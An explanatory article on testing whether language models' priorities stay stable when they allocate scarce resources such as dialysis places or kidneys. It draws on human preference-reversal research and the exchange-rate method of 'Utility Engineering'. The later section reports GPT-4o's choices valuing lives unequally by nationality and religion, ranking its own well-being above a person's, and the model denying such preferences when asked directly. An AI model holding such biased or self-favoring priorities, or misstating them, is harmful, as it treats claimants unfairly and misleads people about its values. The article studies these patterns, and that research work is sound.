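# Testing whether language models' priorities stay stable when they allocate scarce resources

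## What a model's priorities are and what it means for them to be stable

A large language model is a computer program, trained on text, that answers questions in ordinary language. Some of those questions are about who should get something scarce, such as which patient gets a bed, which applicant gets a loan, or which household gets a share of an aid budget. Each answer puts one consideration above another, even if nobody asked for a ranking. A model that gives a bed to a younger patient over one who has waited longer has, in that case, put youth above waiting time. Researchers use "priorities" to mean the pattern across many such answers. To test whether a model's priorities are stable, they check whether the pattern stays the same when the question is asked differently.

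An allocation task is any task in which a model must decide who gets a resource that cannot go to everyone. The people competing for it are the claimants.

### One dialysis place and two patients

In a hypothetical case, a clinic has one open dialysis place and two candidates. Patient A is 40, has a 60 percent chance of doing well on the treatment and has waited two months. Patient B is 65, has an 80 percent chance and has waited nine months. A model asked to choose between them picks Patient B.

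That single answer doesn't show why the model chose Patient B. It may have chosen on the better odds, the longer wait, or the order in which the patients were listed. Further questions can separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. Suppose the model picks the younger patient when only age differs, and the patient with better odds when only the odds differ. It then favors both youth and good odds, but we still don't know how much of one it would give up for the other. To find out, a test can keep the waits equal, hold Patient A at 40 years old with a 60 percent chance of success, and raise the 65-year-old Patient B's chance in steps. Suppose the model picks Patient A when Patient B's chance is 65 or 70 percent, but picks Patient B at 80 percent. Then 25 years of age weigh as much as 10 to 20 percentage points of success, or about 0.6 of a point per year if the switch falls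 in the middle. This figure is an exchange rate, which is the number of units of one good, or lives in one group, that the model's choices treat as equal to one of another. Real studies fit such rates statistically to far more answers than this.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used a similar exercise, with one donor kidney and two patients. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, which favored the younger patient and the lighter drinker. When the two factors conflicted, people tended to put age first, while many of the models put light drinking first. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other facts were, so their choices yield no finite exchange rate between age and the other factors, at least for the age gap the study used, between 30 and 70 years.

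A ranking or weight inferred from choices in this way is a revealed priority, which describes only behavior. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, claim that a model behaves as if its answers came from preference orderings, but they make no claim about the mechanism inside it. A stated priority is the model's answer to a direct question of principle, such as whether age should count in deciding who gets dialysis. Most studies of revealed priorities use forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one of two options and does not allow a tie or a refusal. This makes every answer a comparison, but it hides any tendency to treat two claimants as equals.

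### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors the highest-scoring token. If the only possible tokens are "A" and "B" and B's score is higher by d, the probability of B at temperature T is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). When d is 1, the probability of B is 73 percent at temperature 1, 62 percent at temperature 2 and 88 percent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

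Even at temperature 0, some chance remains, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change a sum slightly. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of sending it the single letter "x". Such fluctuations matter most when the leading options are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured them in four open models and found them significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1.

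Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends on that reasoning, so a small difference early on can affect what comes later. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports sending one prompt twice to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 at temperature 0. The final answers matched, but the derivations differed at the token level, and their lengths differed by about 13 percent. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it, which partly explains the variation.

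### Four properties that go by the name of consistency

The simplest form of stability is giving the same answer when asked the same question again. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer each of 50 clinical dilemmas ten times at temperature 1. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82 percent of the dilemmas. By this measure, today's models are very consistent.

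The choices should also fit one ranking. If the dialysis case had a Patient C, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, a requirement called transitivity. If it prefers C to A, its choices form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in dilemmas where a runaway car must hit one of two people. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Since answers vary from run to run, the researchers used a version of the rule for probabilities, in which if A beats B in 80 percent of runs and B beats C in 70 percent, A should beat C in at least 80 percent. The seven models they tested broke this rule more than random noise around a single ranking would explain, even with the wording and the order of options held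 fixed. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each internally consistent, and that each answer draws on one of them. Their statistical model of this idea often predicts unseen choices better than a single ranking does, though one ranking was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas.

Invariance requires that a priority stay the same when the question is changed in a given way. Researchers call a deliberate change of this kind, such as listing Patient B before Patient A, a perturbation.

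Stability can also mean that a model's choices agree with the priorities it states. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and compared the answers with forced choices in concrete scenarios. The probability of following a given principle shifted between the two by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this gap is probably due to mismatched questions rather than inconsistency. In one scenario a car kills two people to save five, which is a different trade from the one in the general question. Another general question asks what people look for in a partner, and answering it doesn't commit the model to any principle of its own.

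*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes similar distinctions among the human raters whose judgments help train these models. According to the paper, a rater who answers identical questions inconsistently probably has no opinion on the matter. A rater whose answers change with the framing is making up a preference on the spot, and one whose answers depend on the order of the options is likely not doing the task properly. Whether or not these explanations apply to models, they are a reason to report the measures separately rather than combine them into one score.

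A model can pass the tests of repetition and ranking and still fail on invariance. Suppose a model always picks whichever patient the prompt lists first. A tester compares three patients in pairs, always listing A before B, B before C and A before C. The model gives the same answers a hundred times, and they form a ranking with no cycles. But if the tester reverses the order within each pair, the ranking reverses too, because it depends only on which patient is listed first.

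Some real models show a milder form of this. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, between 0.2 and 6 percent of a model's responses went against the majority choice, compared with 17 percent among people. But swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the preferred patient in 0 to 36 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. The 36 percent is a rough estimate, since it represents five of 14 pairs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two Gemini models never switched. Every switch occurred in a pair where the patients had different numbers of dependents, a factor that the models already treated in conflicting ways.

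A model's answers can be inconsistent in ways that asking more often does not fix. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the price of each item, and separately for the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers. Suppose the average estimates are $400 for one flight and $300 for another, but the direct comparison gives a difference of $40. Repeating the questions would make the $100 and $40 differences more precise, but would not bring them closer together. The study found large disagreements of this kind.

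### Which changes should matter

Invariance only makes sense relative to a list of changes that ought to leave the answer alone. For the dialysis case, such a list might begin like this:

| Change to the question | Should it affect who gets the place? |
| --- | --- |
| Patient B comes before Patient A | No |
| The labels are "X" and "Y" instead of "A" and "B" | No |
| The question is in Spanish, in a faithful translation | No |
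| "20 percent risk of failure" replaces "80 percent chance of success" | Disputed |
| Patient B's own drinking helped to damage the kidneys | Disputed |
| Patient B's chance of success is 62 percent, not 80 | It may |
| The place could serve two patients like A, but only one like B | It may |

Even the top rows need some care, because a model could reasonably read a list of patients as a queue, where their order would indicate how long each has waited. A good test states every patient's waiting time, so that the order adds no information.

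There is dispute over whether a model's priorities should stay the same when outcomes are worded as losses instead of gains. The two versions are arithmetically the same, but a speaker who chooses to mention failure may be hinting that failure is the main worry. People's own choices can reverse when the wording changes this way.

Language models are less likely than people to let a patient's past behavior decide who gets a scarce organ. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. About 68 percent of human participants chose the patient without that history. Models that wrote out their reasoning did so 9 percent of the time, and other models 25 percent. Most models chose to decide at random, which the question allowed. In a companion experiment, the models held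 patients as responsible for their behavior as people did. They also rated allocation by past behavior as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.9. So if a tester adds a line about drinking and the answer stays the same, one observer will think the model overlooked a relevant fact, another will think it rightly set the fact aside, and no statistic can settle which of them is right.

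The same fact can also matter to a case in two ways. In the kidney and lung cancer versions of the study, smoking contributed to the disease. In a hip replacement version, smoking did not cause the condition but made recovery harder, so it affected the odds of a good outcome as well as blame. Claude Haiku without written reasoning chose at random in every kidney and lung trial, but gave the hip operation to the non-smoker in 85 percent of trials. Only a few models changed their choices like this, but a tester who treated smoking only as a matter of blame would have misread their results.

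A test should include changes that may rightly alter the answer as well as changes that should not. A model that always gives the place to the younger patient, however the odds change, is consistent but ignores a consideration that may matter. Chandak and colleagues included both kinds of change and measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes between two versions of a question. In three leading models, the flip rate was 3 percent when the researchers repeated the question, under 9 percent when they reworded the vignette, and 23 percent when they reversed its ethical content. A sensible decision-maker's flip rates would rise in the same order. It is hard to judge whether 23 percent is high enough, since reversing one consideration need not overturn a decision that rests on several.

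Researchers have to decide which changes to a scenario may affect the model's choice before they collect data. Otherwise, if the choice flips when the options are worded as losses, a critic can call the flip a bias, the developer can call it sensitivity to risk, and the results will fit both interpretations. For changes that may matter, the plan should also state which way the choice may shift. For example, raising Patient B's chance of success may lead the model to give Patient B the place, but it should never cause Patient B to lose it.

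### Why stability matters

The oldest reason for wanting stable priorities is that similar cases should be treated alike. Two loan applicants with the same income, debts and payment record should get the same decision, and so should two families with the same claim to a benefit. If the decision depends on whose file came first, no policy on credit or need can justify it to whoever was turned down.

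Scale makes the problem worse. Chandak and colleagues gave 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians, and on 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. A patient whose doctor has unusual priorities can seek a second opinion, but a single model used in a thousand clinics gives nearly the same opinion every time, including any unusual priorities. Stability is also limited as a goal, because a perfectly stable model would repeat a bad priority more consistently than an erratic one. It does, however, provide a definite priority that people can examine and object to.

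Stability also affects how useful a safety test is. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) asked four models how strongly they would favor each of two patients, then added one sentence of social background, such as which patient came from a lower-income family. In half of the 32 combinations of model and background, the sentence's effect differed measurably depending on whether the model could see its earlier answer. A test that asks each question in a new conversation would miss this difference.

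The larger task around the choice matters too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed the same pairwise choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across five models, the broad ordering of outcomes held, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In the dialysis example, a shift of that size could raise the weight on each year of age from 0.6 percentage points to about 1.5, so the 25 years between the patients would offset 37 points of success instead of 15. If both patients had waited equally long, the model would then give the place to Patient A in use, after giving it to Patient B in the test.

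## What research on people shows about unstable choices

Psychologists found similar shifts in people's choices decades before anyone looked for them in language models. Many tests of models copy those experiments' designs, so it helps to know what the originals measured and how researchers explained the results.

### Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students 12 pairs of bets and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both are worth a little under $4 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at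 which they would sell the right to play each. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported detailed results for six pairs that had no bets in common, and the other six gave nearly identical results.

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they put a higher price on the risky one. This is a preference reversal, in which two ways of asking produce opposite rankings of the same options. When the students chose the risky bet, they put a higher price on the safe one only 6 percent of the time. They weren't indifferent when they reversed after choosing the safe bet, since they had rated the strength of that choice at 3.1 on a 4-point scale, about the same as when their choices and prices agreed.

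Careless answers alone can't explain this. Suppose each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p in both tasks, but sometimes answers wrongly, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the answers favor the safe bet in both tasks, d the share in which they favor the risky bet in both, b the share with the common reversal, and c the share with the rare one. Then, whatever the error rates are, p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c). For the students' answers, the right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25.

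Playing for real money reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money and answered every question three times, and they were reminded of their earlier answers before the third. They still reversed after 56 percent of their safe choices. One student, in an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550. The researchers pressed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after learning how a trader could exploit the inconsistency to drain their points. Two refused to change anything. In a follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same researchers found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

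### Wrong prices or circular choices

A reversal like this could arise because the person misprices a bet, or because their choices run in a circle, where they prefer the safe bet to the risky one, the risky one to a sum of cash, and that cash to the safe bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, distinguished these explanations by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash.

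Suppose someone picks the safe bet over the risky one, but prices the risky bet at $6 and the safe one at $3.50. The researchers then offer $4 in place of each bet. If the person would rather have the $4 than the risky bet, the $6 price was too high. There are four possible combinations:

| Risky bet or cash? | Safe bet or cash? | Source of the reversal | Share of reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
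| Cash | Cash | The risky bet's price is too high | 66% |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both prices are wrong | 18% |
| Risky bet | Cash | The choices run in a circle | 10% |
| Risky bet | Safe bet | The safe bet's price is too low | 6% |

Overpricing of the risky bet contributed to about 84 percent of the reversals. The mix of causes may differ in other settings, since later experiments with delayed payments found many circular choices as well as overpricing. To adapt the design to patients, researchers could replace the cash with a fixed number of people who receive a minor treatment.

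Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that a feature counts for more when it comes in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar payoff gets more weight than the probability. Changing the units tests this explanation. When people value bets in probabilities instead of dollars, and the analysis allows for randomness in their choices, the reversals no longer need a separate explanation. In the dialysis example, a tester could ask how many extra months of waiting would make the two patients' claims equal, and separately ask how many extra percentage points of success would make them equal. If scale compatibility affects the answers, waiting time should get more weight in the first question than in the second.

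Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) favor a different account, in which the question format changes how people combine the facts. Under certain conditions, their participants seemed to add probability and payoff when rating a bet's attractiveness, but multiply them when setting a price. If that is right, adjusting the weights won't convert an exchange rate from one format into the other, because people use a different formula in each.

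### Lives saved, lives lost and lives against money

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain program. A second group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain program. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that people tend to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and to seek it when they look like losses.

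Some researchers doubt that the two versions mean the same thing. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the effect vanished when the text made the number exact. Other researchers have found the effect even with exact wording. A tester studying gains and losses should therefore state both the number saved and the number who die in every version.

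In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic compared choosing with another task, called matching. One group chose between two highway-safety programs, one that would hold yearly deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and one that would hold them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds chose the program with fewer deaths. Another group saw the same programs with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. More than 90 percent of their answers implied a preference for the cheaper program. Most people in the choice group were therefore willing to spend the extra $43 million, or about $614,000 for each additional life saved, but few in the matching group were.

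The researchers call this the prominence effect, in which the more important feature gets more weight in a choice than in matching. Picking the program that saves more lives is easy to justify, while filling in a number forces people to decide how much the extra lives are worth. Scale compatibility could also explain the result, because answering in dollars may have led the matchers to give cost more weight. To separate the two, a tester can have some people fill in a missing number of deaths instead. If scale compatibility plays a role, lives should then weigh more than when people fill in a cost. If prominence does too, lives should still weigh less than in a direct choice. Exchange rates from any forced-choice study may therefore exaggerate whatever consideration sounds most important.

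People can also rank two options differently depending on whether they see them together or separately. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, $24 against $20. Hsee's explanation, which he calls evaluability, is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number hardly affects the price they offer unless they can compare it with another, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Consistent with this, the reversal disappeared in an experiment with CD players when Hsee told people the usual range of a technical measure of sound quality. An aid applicant's "vulnerability score of 61" is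 probably also hard to judge alone, so a test that scores applicants one at a time should state the range.

### Whether there is a preference to find

These explanations leave open whether people already have a ranking that the question distorts, or form one only when asked. On the second view, people construct their preferences as they answer, using whatever information the question makes easy to use. Scale compatibility, prominence and evaluability then describe how they do this, and neither the choice nor the price is a mistake.

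In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had people consider an arbitrary price, in some cases one made from the digits of their social security number, before saying what they would pay for ordinary products. People with higher numbers offered more, but each person's later offers were still higher for better products. So a set of answers can fit a single ranking even when its overall level depends on an arbitrary first question. A test of allocation could therefore vary the opening case and check whether the later answers change with it.

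*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that people may settle into a view only after some practice, so their first few choices may not reflect their eventual preferences. The paper also distinguishes preferences over actions from broader values. A person could keep valuing equality over efficiency and still change their mind about which of two patients to choose on that basis.

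### Order, language and trade-offs between patients

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise makes moral judgments less sensitive to the order in which cases are presented. Participants judged whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether it is acceptable to push someone in front of it to save the five. People were more likely to rate the two acts as equivalent if they saw the pushing case first. Professional philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's, and the order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterward. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or among people who had to pause and consider other ways of describing the case.

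Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that the language of a problem also affects people's choices. In one experiment, 18 percent of people who read the problem in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 44 percent of those who read it in a foreign language they had learned. In the diversion case, about 80 percent agreed to act in either language. A common explanation is that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. The contrast between the two cases supports this explanation, since poor comprehension should have affected both.

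Health economists ask people about exchange rates directly, using a method called the person trade-off. A typical question is how many people in one group would have to be treated to do as much good as treating ten people in another. The answers should multiply. If treating ten 20-year-olds is as good as treating 20 people aged 50, and treating ten 50-year-olds is as good as treating 30 people aged 70, then treating ten 20-year-olds should be as good as treating 60 people aged 70. Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya tested this with members of the public in 2003, and very few people's answers multiplied correctly. The average answers did, once the researchers excluded people whose answers didn't form a consistent ranking. An average exchange rate can therefore look coherent when very few individuals' answers are.

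### How often people change their own kidney decisions

People also change their answers when nothing about the question has changed, so all these effects need to be compared with a baseline. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this for kidney allocation. Participants chose between two patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The paper's two studies were small, with 19 and 52 people in the final analysis.

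When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, each person gave the same answer about 99 percent of the time. On the pairs that divided people, 10 to 14 percent of answers went against the person's own usual choice. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study always gave the same answer on all six pairs. These results are evidence against the idea that people construct every preference from scratch, but they are compatible with people doing so in close cases.

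People depart from their usual choice 10 to 14 percent of the time, but two answers to the same question differ more often than that. If someone makes their usual choice 86 percent of the time, two answers will differ in 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 percent of cases. The group average is a little lower because some people never waver and others often do. For the least stable pair, it is roughly 20 percent, based on the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report. This average is the right figure to compare with a model's flip rate on a repeated question.

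People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, by four to five seconds for one pair of patients, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability. Their choices were also less stable when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. Models of two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80 percent of possible patient pairs, only slightly more than the 73 to 75 percent for two different people. Some of that disagreement comes from the fitting, because even for an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule without error, models of different sessions agreed only 88 percent of the time.

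Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6 to 20 percent of answers went against the person's usual choice, with more changes on pairs with harder trade-offs. Some people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. The first pattern could mean that people were tired and taking shortcuts, or that they had worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that it isn't possible to tell which from the choices alone.

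### When people can flip a coin

Everyone in these kidney studies had to choose a patient. But in *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 15 pairs of kidney patients to two groups and let one group answer that a coin flip should decide. That group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers. On one pair, 54 of the 60 people without the option picked the same patient, but only 22 of the 62 people with the option picked that patient, while 35 chose the coin flip.

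One group could flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients, while another had to choose. In the first group, the more popular patients got 77 percent of the vote if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89 percent if flips were ignored. In the group that had to choose, they got 83 percent, and statistical tests ruled out both ways of counting the flips. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when forced to choose, so they leaned toward that patient.

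People may want a coin flip because the patients seem too similar, because both have strong claims, or because each is better in some respect. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues turned such reasons into mathematical models, and no single model fit everyone. They also report that when the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other four, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip when they could have one. A forced choice can make a difference that people consider trivial look like a firm priority.

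### What carries over to language models

Experiments designed for people can be used on language models almost unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues gave models the text of earlier human studies and treated each conversation as one participant, so a model could see its previous answers within a conversation but not those from other conversations. The overall results stayed the same when they asked each question in isolation. Tversky and Kahneman needed separate groups for the two versions of their disease problem because a person who has read one may recognize the other, but a tester can give both versions to the same model in separate conversations and compare its answers directly, provided that no memory feature links them.

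The explanations for unstable choices in people apply less well to language models. A model doesn't get tired or change mood from one session to the next. A long conversation can still affect its answers, but only through the text, which the tester controls. Both people and models choose inconsistently between closely matched options, though a model may do so only because it samples randomly between options with similar probabilities. The emotional explanation of the foreign-language effect has no obvious counterpart in models either, so if a model's priorities differ between languages, researchers will need to look for another cause, such as differences in the training text.

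Models' training data probably also includes descriptions of the famous experiments. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of the disease problem may be reproducing a textbook's explanation. One that chooses the safe bet but prices the risky one higher, as several models do, may be imitating the human answers in that data. Changing only the numbers doesn't rule this out, because the problem remains recognizable. A better test is to keep the problem's structure but change the story, for example to loan applicants with different repayment odds and loan sizes, and check whether the result matches the original.

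## Turning choices into a trade-off rate

Much of the current debate about models' priorities goes back to one calculation. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers derived this figure from a large set of answers, each just the letter A or B, rather than asking the model for it directly, so its meaning depends on how they converted those answers into a ratio.

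### From letters to utilities

The procedure starts with a list of one-sentence descriptions of outcomes. The main list in *Utility Engineering* has 500 entries, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. To find an exchange rate, researchers write outcomes that specify a quantity of a good, such as one, ten or a hundred people from a given country surviving a terminal illness.

Mazeika and colleagues showed the model two outcomes at a time and had it choose the state of the world it would prefer by answering with a single letter. They asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 1, ten times in each order.

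Comparing all 500 outcomes with each other would take 124,750 pairs. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report using 8,965, or about 7 percent. An algorithm starts with random pairs and fits provisional utilities, then looks for new pairs whose utilities seem close and whose outcomes have been in few comparisons so far. Close pairs are the most useful because a model's choice between very different outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, is easy to predict without collecting 20 answers.

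The next step turns the answers into probabilities. If a model picks Patient A in nine of ten trials when Patient A comes first, and in three of ten when Patient A comes second, the estimated probability of picking Patient A is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. Averaging over both orders is meant to cancel position bias, a tendency to favor an option because of its place in the list. For example, a model that always picks whichever patient comes first ends up at 50 percent.

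GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. In both orders, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. A simpler explanation is that the model has a slight bias toward the letter A, which determines the answer only when the options are close in value. Averaging makes sense under either explanation, but it loses information. The resulting 50 percent doesn't mean that GPT-4o values a car at exactly $3,000, because every sum in the range where the bias determines the answer would give the same result.

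The probabilities then go into a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μx and variance σx². The language model behaves as if it drew one utility for each of the two outcomes and picked the higher, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. It is 50 percent at 0, 84 percent at 1 and 98 percent at 2. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones.

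The last step is to check the fit on held-out pairs, which are pairs not used in the fitting. Suppose every variance is 1, and the model picks Patient A over Patient B, and Patient B over Patient C, 69 percent of the time each. Each gap in mean utility is then 0.7, so the gap between A and C, the held-out pair, should be 1.4, and the model should pick A over C about 84 percent of the time. If it picks A only half the time, these utilities are wrong, however well they fit the first two pairs.

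### What *Utility Engineering* found

Mazeika and colleagues ran this procedure on 23 models, 18 of them open and five proprietary. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its majority choice in 92.0 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Cycles were also rarer in more capable models. In the largest ones, the chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 percent, whereas it would be 25 percent if a coin flip settled every pair.

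These results partly reflect which outcomes were on the list. It includes both coffee mugs and global disasters, so most random pairs are easy to compare, and a model can score well without a firm ranking of similar outcomes. Allocation tasks often require comparing similar outcomes, as did the runaway-car dilemmas in which Chawla and colleagues found a cycle.

Further tests examined whether the utilities are more than a summary of the answers. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. In larger models, a simple linear formula could also predict the utilities from internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Mazeika and colleagues also trained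 a small Llama model to imitate a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on held-out questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

The paper concludes that language models have acquired value systems that shape what they do. It gives good evidence that the models' answers reflect a fairly consistent ranking, but weaker evidence that this ranking governs their behavior outside a questionnaire, since even the question about a museum fire is hypothetical.

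The exchange rates attracted the most attention. GPT-4o's choices ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They gave about ten Christian lives the same value as one atheist life. They also ranked the model's own well-being, measured in years of healthy life, above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

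### How a mild lean becomes a dramatic ratio

To compute these rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of people, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope a measures how strongly utility changes with N, and b is the utility of one person from that group. Because of the logarithm, going from one person to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to 100. The curve often fit the utilities very closely, and the researchers left out goods for which it did not.

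The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two groups have equal utility. Suppose both groups have the same slope a, but the first group's b is higher by a gap g. Setting a ln N₁ + b₁ equal to a ln N₂ + b₂ gives

N₂ / N₁ = exp(g / a)

The table compares two imaginary models with the same gap of 0.7 and different slopes. All variances are 1.

| | Slope a = 1 | Slope a = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
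| Chance of picking the favored group when numbers are equal | 69% | 69% |
| Chance of picking 20 people over 10 from the same group | 69% | 55% |
| Exchange rate between the groups | about 2 | about 16 |

At equal numbers, both models show the same mild preference for one group. The second model's choices barely change with the number of survivors, so it takes about 16 people from the other group to offset that preference. Its high exchange rate comes mostly from this insensitivity to numbers rather than from strong favoritism, but the insensitivity is still a serious fault in a model that allocates medical care.

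A rate of ten to one, like the one for American and Japanese lives, could come from a large gap between the groups or from a small slope. With a slope of 1, the gap would have to be 2.3, and the model would pick the favored group 95 percent of the time at equal numbers. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of 0.23 would produce the same rate, but the model would pick the favored group only 56 percent of the time at equal numbers. Researchers should therefore report the slope and the choice probability at equal numbers along with each exchange rate.

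If the slopes differ between groups, no single exchange rate exists. Suppose the utility of saving N people is ln N for the first group and 0.5 ln N + 0.7 for the second. One person in the second group then counts as much as two in the first, but 100 people in the second count only as much as 20 in the first. The second group seems favored when the numbers are small and disfavored when they are large, so a report also needs to state the quantity at which the rate applies.

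### Giving each attribute a weight

A Thurstonian model fitted in this way gives each outcome its own utility, so it can't predict a choice about a patient who wasn't on the list. For claimants who differ in measurable ways, researchers can use a logit model instead, which gives each attribute a weight. For the dialysis patients, it might be

V = w₁ × age + w₂ × chance of success + w₃ × months waited

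P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

The exchange rate between two attributes is the ratio of their weights. If the fitted weights are −0.06 for each year of age and 0.10 for each percentage point of success, one year of age offsets 0.6 points of success, as in the dialysis example. If the two patients have waited equally long, Patient B's 20-point advantage adds 2.0 and the 25 extra years subtract 1.5, leaving Patient B ahead by 0.5. The model should therefore pick Patient B 62 percent of the time. If Patient B's chance of success fell from 80 to 65 percent, the prediction would drop to 27 percent.

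A logit can also measure position bias instead of averaging it away. The researcher adds a constant to V for the patient listed first. If the fitted constant is 0.3, being listed first is worth as much as three points of success or five years of age. Most readers will find this comparison easier to judge than a correlation or a flip rate.

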